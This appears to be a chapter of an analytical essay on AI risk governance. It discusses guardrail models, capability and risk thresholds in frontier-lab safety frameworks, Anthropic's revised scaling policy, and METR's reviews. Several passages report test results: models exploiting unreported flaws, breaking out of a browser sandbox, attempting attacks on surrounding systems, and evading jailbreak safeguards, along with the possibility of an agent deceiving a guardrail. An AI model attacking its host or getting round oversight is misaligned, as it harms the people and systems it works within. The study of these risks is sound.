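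Another objection applies when a Scientist AI guards a different, more powerful model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems about filters that such a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt. It also questions why anyone would use the untrusted model if the guardrail were just as capable.

Bengio partly concedes the first point. He told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail may need less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he accepted that a separately trained agent could find actions whose risk the guardrail misjudges, and that no guardrail can withstand a completely adversarial agent. Optimising against a reward model creates the same problem.

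Bengio sees the guardrail mainly as a way to reduce risk while LawZero develops a safer agent. In that agent, one neural network would both choose actions and predict harm, and training would keep it from exploiting cases where its harm predictions are unreliable. This design answers the objection in principle, but the 2026 paper doesn't analyse the safety of such agents.

A Predictor might also have information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues add a component called the Explainer, which proposes written reasons for the Predictor to evaluate, but they accept that information the system can't put into words could stay hidden. When asked in 2025 which part of the project might be hardest, Bengio said that the system's statements might drift from their ordinary meaning. He suggested tests comparing its use of language with a normal language model's.

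### Evidence from experiments

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that LawZero planned to train small models from scratch and to fine-tune existing ones, to see whether they became more honest without losing ability. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch.

Tests of other prediction-based guardrails give some reason for caution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions a larger role in an agent's decisions didn't steadily improve safety. Using predictions to constrain the agent's actions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. These constraints could also reduce the number of tasks completed, and they cost much more to run. The study didn't test Scientist AI, so it doesn't show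 whether a Predictor trained in Bengio's way would do better.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls. Independent checks are especially useful here because they can catch the Predictor's errors in both its answers and its harm estimates.

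## How do company safety frameworks turn estimates of risk into required action?

Monitoring, access controls and independent checks cost money and delay products, so AI developers have to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need them. The leading developers explain how they will decide in published safety frameworks. Unlike a filter, which applies its threshold to one request at a time, a safety framework applies a threshold to a whole model before the company releases it or trains it further.

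### From a test result to a safeguard

The decision takes four steps. For cyberattacks, testers first measure what the model can do to a practice target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built one called The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

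The company then judges what such a result means outside the test, for example whether the model could break into a real business. Next it estimates the harm that would follow, which also depends on how many attackers would use the model and how well their targets could defend themselves. Finally, it chooses safeguards. It can add caution at any of these steps.

| Step | A cautious choice |
|---|---|
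| Test result | Give the model more attempts and more computing power |
| Capability judgement | Assume the model has the ability unless tests rule it out |
| Risk estimate | Use a high figure for the number of attackers or the damage |
| Safeguards | Require more protection than the estimate calls for |

Safety margins multiply when people at each step of a risk assessment add their own. If the testers, the people who judge the capability and the people who estimate the harm each double their figure to be safe, the executives who choose the safeguards will see eight times the expected harm. The executives may then add their own margin without knowing about the others. If only the executives added caution and everyone else gave their best estimate, it would be much clearer how cautious the company is.

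### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that directly trigger specified safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the probability or expected amount of harm.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000.

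A model's abilities are only a rough guide to its risk, but testers can measure them more reliably than they can estimate harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. A company first sets a limit on the risk of harm. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses for most of its decisions.

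They offer several arguments for this. A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm, which is what society cares about. It also lets a company apply the same limit, in deaths or dollars, to different dangers. If the company instead chooses a capability threshold separately for each danger, it may accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit before it has an estimate makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company can also look for cheaper or better safeguards, as long as they keep the risk below the limit.

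The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A general-purpose technology also has so many effects that someone has to decide which ones to count. Thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

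Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or run more tests, but not necessarily stop. This is sensible when estimates are poor, but it weakens one of the arguments for having a threshold, because a company that can overrule it can still decide afterwards that a risk is acceptable.

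### Turning a limit on harm into a level of ability

Suppose a company will accept at most $100 million a year in expected damage from cyberattacks that its model makes possible. It expects 2,000 such attacks a year, each of which would cost the victim $1 million if it succeeded. The highest acceptable success rate is then

$100 million / (2,000 × $1 million) = 5%

Real networks have defenders, so the company assumes the model will succeed a tenth as often in real attacks as on a practice network. It therefore sets its capability threshold at a 50% completion rate on the practice network. The company is unsure how much damage an attack would do, so it also tries damage estimates ten times lower and higher.

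| Damage per successful attack | Highest acceptable success rate in real attacks | Capability threshold on the practice network |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | None, because even a perfect score keeps damage below the limit |
| $1 million | 5% | 50% |
| $10 million | 0.5% | 5% |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and that Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. If The Last Ones were the company's practice network, neither model would need safeguards at the low figure for damage, only Mythos Preview would at the middle figure, and both would at the high figure.

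A tenfold error in the number of attacks, or in the assumed gap between practice and reality, would change the threshold tenfold. The strictest threshold also needs more testing, because a model that completes the network 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company would share and that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then compare the expected harm with and without AI.

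For cyberattacks, they divide an estimated $500 billion a year in worldwide damage among ten types of attack, then estimate how much damage a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add, depending on who could use it.

| Access to the model | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
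| Only vetted users | $0.32 billion |
| Only the company's staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The reference point is $1 billion, the amount of property damage a single incident must cause to count as catastrophic under California's AI safety law, SB-53. The comparison is loose because the figure is applied here to a yearly total. To stay below it, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

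The dollar figures are illustrative. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every figure in the table rises or falls with it. Anterola and colleagues also assumed the effect of each kind of access rather than measuring it, and left out how AI helps defenders. They put most weight on the finding that the figure for public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds across the whole confidence interval.

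Under their lowest cyber threshold, a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete The Last Ones at all, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. They fix this budget because increasing it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Higher thresholds would cover finding vulnerabilities without human help and breaking into well-defended targets.

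The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, but the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval it uses is above zero after any success, so one completion is enough. That is reasonable, since a model that has completed the network once is evidently able to. The bigger problem is that the test may miss a model that completes the network only occasionally, because it may fail every attempt.

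The cyber threshold doesn't follow from the harm calculation. By that calculation, a model that never completes The Last Ones would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, mostly through phishing and other simple attacks, so a $1 billion limit would require safeguards for much weaker models. Anterola and colleagues instead set the threshold at the point where models first completed the whole network, and they say their choice would stand even if the harm figures changed. The threshold is therefore not an example of the method Koessler and colleagues recommend.

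For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can set a sound threshold yet. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, possibly enhance it, prepare it for use, deliver it and avoid detection. AI help at a stage that attackers already get through 80% of the time can raise their overall chance of success by at most a factor of 1.25, compared with up to a factor of 20 at a stage they get through 5% of the time. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, while the hardest stages involve physical work and practical skill. There have also been almost no sophisticated modern attacks to use as a baseline.

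They do describe what a threshold would look like if experts supplied estimates for each stage. Analysts would run many simulations that reflect the experts' uncertainty. The threshold might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in 10% of the simulations, with the increase coming from the hardest stages. Requiring this in only 10% of simulations, rather than half, is another way to add caution.

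A proposed threshold for automated AI research is based on the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm, because such research could make many other risks worse and there is no precedent from which to estimate the damage. The threshold is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

This comes from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's refers to making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's refers to doubling the normal rate of progress. If "several months" means three, and the doubling lasts a year, both produce an extra year's worth of progress:

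(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

Anterola and colleagues measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's score rose about 2.7 times as fast as its earlier trend, which is below the proposed threshold of five times. But the proposal could miss a long, steady acceleration. A company that progressed at three times the trend for a year would gain two extra years' worth of progress without reaching the threshold.

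### How the frameworks differ

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each main danger. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes closer to a risk threshold. It applies when a model gives enough help with serious attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it is not quantified. OpenAI's thresholds describe only what the model can do, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

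Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) has published Risk Reports that quantify risk across its deployed models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can ask for outside review of these reports.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that the Code calls on companies to model the risks, and they argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model and can't replace it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document that aligns its practices with the Code and with California law.

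| Framework | Who estimates the risk | What triggers action | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The company, through an internal advisory group | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release; for Critical, also during development |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The company | Enough added ability to cause severe expected harm | Protective measures, such as a set level of security for automated AI research |
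| Anthropic (May 2026) | The company, with possible outside review | Capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research | For weapons, a strong argument that the model doesn't significantly raise the chance of catastrophe |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | The company, with outside evaluators in many cases | Risk levels that the company defines, with a safety margin | The company goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable |

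Under all four frameworks, companies therefore make both the estimate and the main decision. Touzet and colleagues sketch an alternative that would separate the estimate from the threshold: developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a limit set in advance. The table may soon be out of date, since OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

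A framework may also lack a threshold for a particular danger. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, a cybersecurity test, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it meets OpenAI's definition of High. But it didn't trigger any requirements in Anthropic's policy, because that policy has no cyber threshold. A company can still take precautions that its framework doesn't require, as Anthropic does with the filters for its Fable models, which block many cybersecurity requests.

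Vague wording leaves a lot to the company's judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's earlier thresholds had a fairly precise number, and that Anthropic didn't say how it would measure this. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, read literally, its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons already covered many models. It didn't apply that reading, because it thought the wording didn't match the danger it had in mind. It revised the threshold in May.

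### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could release a model with its standard safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Otherwise the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include stronger security against theft of the model and filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

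Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month. In one of its trials, the model's help raised participants' scores for planning work with biological agents by a factor of 1.82. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower weapons threshold, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. It will add safeguards if its rule is to do so when the chance is at least 10%, but not if its rule is to wait until the chance is above 90%. By the formula for action thresholds, the first rule implies that failing to add needed safeguards is nine times as bad as adding needless ones, and the second implies the reverse. Anthropic's policy resembles the first rule, though it doesn't give a percentage.

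Anthropic was less strict about what the safeguards had to cover. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A company can therefore be cautious in judging a model's abilities but less cautious in choosing its safeguards.

OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

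On 1 September OpenAI went further and concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. A model reaches this level if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Anthropic had not reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.

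OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

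Later outside tests mostly support the rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest practice network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, this network has strong security and no planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. AISI says the result supports the Critical rating, although nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

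Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard that involved real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so a stricter reader could have withheld the rating.

The Critical rating didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing Astra, but it required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Constantin estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

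AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show whether those safeguards work. OpenAI relies partly on its own tests to assess them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding systems instead of work on the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in the first test, so an attacker who can keep trying may succeed, though OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model lets through.

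OpenAI judged from this evidence that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not publish an estimate of the remaining risk or a figure for how much risk would be acceptable. Outsiders can test whether Astra is as capable as OpenAI says, but without these figures they can't compare the risk of releasing it with a limit. A safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, could make OpenAI's judgement easier to examine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, still describes safety cases as an aspiration.

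## What happens to an estimate when a costly action depends on it?

Under the main safety frameworks, a company estimates the risk from its own models and also bears the burden of any action the estimate triggers. The filter in the malware example gives a request the same score whatever the consequences of refusing it. People who estimate risk for their employer may find it harder to ignore the consequences, because a high estimate can mean months of delay.

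Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it estimates at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It chose 10% by weighing the cost of delay against the harm from failing to detect a crossing. Its analysts then get mixed test results that could reasonably support any estimate from 8% to 20%. The estimate can come out at 8% without anyone lying if managers ask for more tests after a worrying result but accept a reassuring one straight away. The cost of delay then affects the decision twice, through both the threshold and the estimate. If this lowers every estimate by 40%, the 10% threshold works like one of about 17%, and outsiders can't see that it has changed.

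The temptation to adjust an estimate grows as the action that depends on it becomes more costly and the evidence more ambiguous. By early 2026, Anthropic faced both problems with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it responded by making its actions depend less strictly on its risk estimates.

### What version 3.0 changed

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments that tied capability thresholds to required safeguards. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

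Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares it with the earlier policy.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | An implied commitment to pause | No such commitment |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at a later capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
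| When AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic pursues its own published goals; a "strong argument" about risk is an industry recommendation |
| Reporting | System cards for individual models | Also a Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months |

The two policies differ less than the table suggests. A footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, Anthropic also keeps its existing ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start by promising strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, whereas it now starts by promising less and will add more if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

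### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had expected crossing a threshold to be a clear event that it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

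Anthropic could handle this doubt by adding safeguards as a precaution while they were practical, as it did with Claude Opus 4. It expected the safeguards for later levels to be much harder to implement. The research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also saw little interest in safety rules from the US government, and argued that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones.

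Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that tying automatic consequences to a threshold can distort the risk estimate itself. If declaring a threshold crossed leads to very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare it, and the public gets a misleading picture of the risk. Removing the automatic consequence should make it easier for the company to be honest.

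This argument identifies a real problem, but it supports more than one solution. If a company can't be trusted to estimate a risk when a high estimate would commit it to expensive action, it could keep that commitment and let somebody else make the estimate. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's reply that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports more broadly. Version 3.0 also doesn't completely remove the incentive to underestimate risk, since an alarming Risk Report could still put off customers or bring in regulators.

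### The case against

The critics' best argument is that if an estimate doesn't require any particular action, the company is free to decide what to do. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic could conclude that a risk was unacceptably high, publish that conclusion, explain why it was going ahead anyway, and still comply. This loses one benefit of setting a limit in advance, because the pressure that used to distort the estimate can distort the decision instead.

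Some critics add that a company hasn't really committed to anything if it can rewrite its commitments at any time. If they are right, Anthropic gave up little in February, but its new promises aren't worth much either.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They see three options for a company that can't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It can pause and fall behind. It can keep the promise to pause and use the escape clause, which gives it a reason to claim that its model adds little to the existing risk. Or it can drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They value the Risk Reports, which also cover some unreleased models and explain why Anthropic chose to proceed.

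They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a pause would have attracted attention that a published report won't. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. And they think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, for example by requiring its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain level of ability.

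### The AI research threshold in 2026

The threshold for AI-accelerated research was the first hard test of the new policy. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument using some unpublished material from Anthropic. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and one missing answer was counted as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

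METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, even though AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers. That became the main question over the summer.

Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged into its production systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest tests had also saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to register improvement. Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's statement that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2".

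METR saw the private version of that report and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version described the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2", which would also be true of 1.1, so its readers couldn't tell how close the company was to its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration.

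Anthropic's own position changed quickly that month, as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Share prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
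| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The determination fits Karnofsky's argument. Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to keep central records of its critical AI development, search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and work on security and alignment, but it did not require Anthropic to stop training. A company facing a compulsory pause might have read the same evidence differently.

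But other incentives also favored disclosure. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, and a company selling shares may benefit from telling buyers that its research is speeding up. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. One declaration made in these circumstances can't show that the new policy generally produces more honest estimates.

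### Disagreement about the evidence

Some of the dispute over the threshold is about how fast Anthropic's progress has been. METR estimated that by October it was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The answer depends on which models analysts count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue the pace hasn't changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

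People also disagree about what caused the speed-up. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but its reasons are redacted.

More data could narrow these disagreements, but when a threshold is 2 and the best estimate is close to 2, small changes in method will keep switching the answer between yes and no. Publishing the estimate and its range every time, whether the estimate is above or below the threshold, would be more informative.

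### Disagreement about what the threshold means

Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. The policy applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress. Mythos 5.2 could therefore fail to meet the threshold and the company could meet it the next day, because the system card assessed one model, while the filing concerned where the company was heading.

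Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. Version 3.0 referred to fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July the policy compared current progress both with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended period it had seen without such help. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 10 points a year, rose by 12 a year in its fastest earlier period, and now rises by 21. Progress is 2.1 times the normal rate but 1.75 times the fastest earlier rate, so it has doubled only against the normal rate.

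Another question is how much of the doubling AI itself must cause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the total is a factor of 2, they put AI's part at about 1.7, which matches

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

To meet the policy's threshold, it must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of a doubling in pace, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. A reader who thinks AI alone has to double the pace would conclude that Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

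Doubling the rate of progress is also a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra explains that progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better methods, so methods might have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. By the same simple model, researchers who worked twice as fast would raise the overall rate of progress by only 20% to 30%. Evidence that AI has doubled a team's productivity therefore doesn't show that the team has reached Anthropic's threshold.

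Finally, nobody has settled how sure Anthropic must be that a threshold has been crossed before treating it as crossed. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Someone who puts the chance at 40% would lean that way and still call a crossing plausible, so METR and Anthropic may have agreed about the evidence more than their public conclusions suggest. With Opus 4, Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. By that rule, a 40% chance would have been more than enough in August. Anthropic could settle this for future cases by publishing the probability it will use.

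### What followed the determination

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident. The company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the model's release, and quotes Amodei on earlier releases that Anthropic paused while it improved its filters against misuse.

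The delay is evidence against the assumption that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding rule. It also illustrates the critics' point, because Anthropic chose when to stop and will choose when to restart. Amodei wrote that the delay could be extended if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but he gave no measure that outsiders could check. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so a short delay may cost a company less than it fears, though we can infer little from this about a year-long pause.

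### Ways to keep the estimate honest

METR's reviews are good evidence for using outside estimators. METR caught a miscounted survey answer, an argument that left out partial automation, and a public statement that understated the acceleration. Anthropic also prepared changes to the February report, and METR assessed them in an updated review. But outsiders can be wrong too. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

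METR's review is limited because METR can see only what Anthropic shows it. The policy requires outside review only if a model is "highly capable", which Williams and Freund call a very high bar, and the report is significantly redacted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but The Next Web reported after the August report that it had not done so. Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires by giving METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". An evaluator who works inside the company can look for evidence that nobody thought to include in a report. But an evaluator that may lose its access after a harsh finding also has a reason to understate the risk, so the company should not be able to withdraw that access at will.

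Fixing the threshold in advance addresses a different problem, which is that a company can report the risk honestly and still avoid the action by changing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report accepts that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold.

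The old wording may have described the danger poorly, and a company shouldn't have to keep a bad threshold. Anthropic had revised version 3.0 four times by July, and it publishes marked-up copies that show each change. It would be safer if a looser threshold took effect only after a delay, with the company reporting its results under both wordings in the meantime. Readers could then tell whether a model had become less dangerous or the rule had become more lenient.

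A company that overrides a threshold can at least publish its reasons. Risk Reports already do some of this. Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve any report that justifies a decision partly by how little Anthropic's models add to the risk from other companies' models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them for disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld. Published reasons help most when they include the estimated risk, the limit the company is exceeding, and what would make it stop. Publishing reasons is still a weak remedy alone, because a company can give bad reasons and proceed.

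Redaction limits all these remedies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate safety concern. But the removed material includes forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its 10 November determination on its expectations for such models. An estimate based on expectations gives earlier warning than one based on past results, but is harder for outsiders to check.

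METR's agreement with Anthropic offers some protection because it allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions, list the kinds of evidence affected, and share its main conclusions about risk. A stronger rule would let a company hide the evidence but never the reviewer's estimate or its range, and would let a public body see everything. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

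Another option is to make the action depend less on anyone's estimate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Nolan reports that one such limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A fixed wait applies however dangerous the company thinks the model is, so the company has less to gain from a low risk estimate. Somebody still has to decide which models count as significantly more powerful, and a company that wants to avoid the wait would have a reason to describe its new model as a small improvement.

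## Are estimates of risk free of value judgements, and who should set the threshold?

Even an evaluator with nothing to gain from a low estimate has to make choices that the evidence doesn't settle. A tester has to decide when to stop looking for a dangerous ability, and someone labelling training data has to decide whether an ambiguous request counts as harmful. Philosophers have argued since the late 1940s about whether such choices are partly moral. If they are, the people who estimate a risk have already made part of the decision about how cautious to be.

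### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't do their work without ethical judgements:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
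5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
6. So scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

We would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

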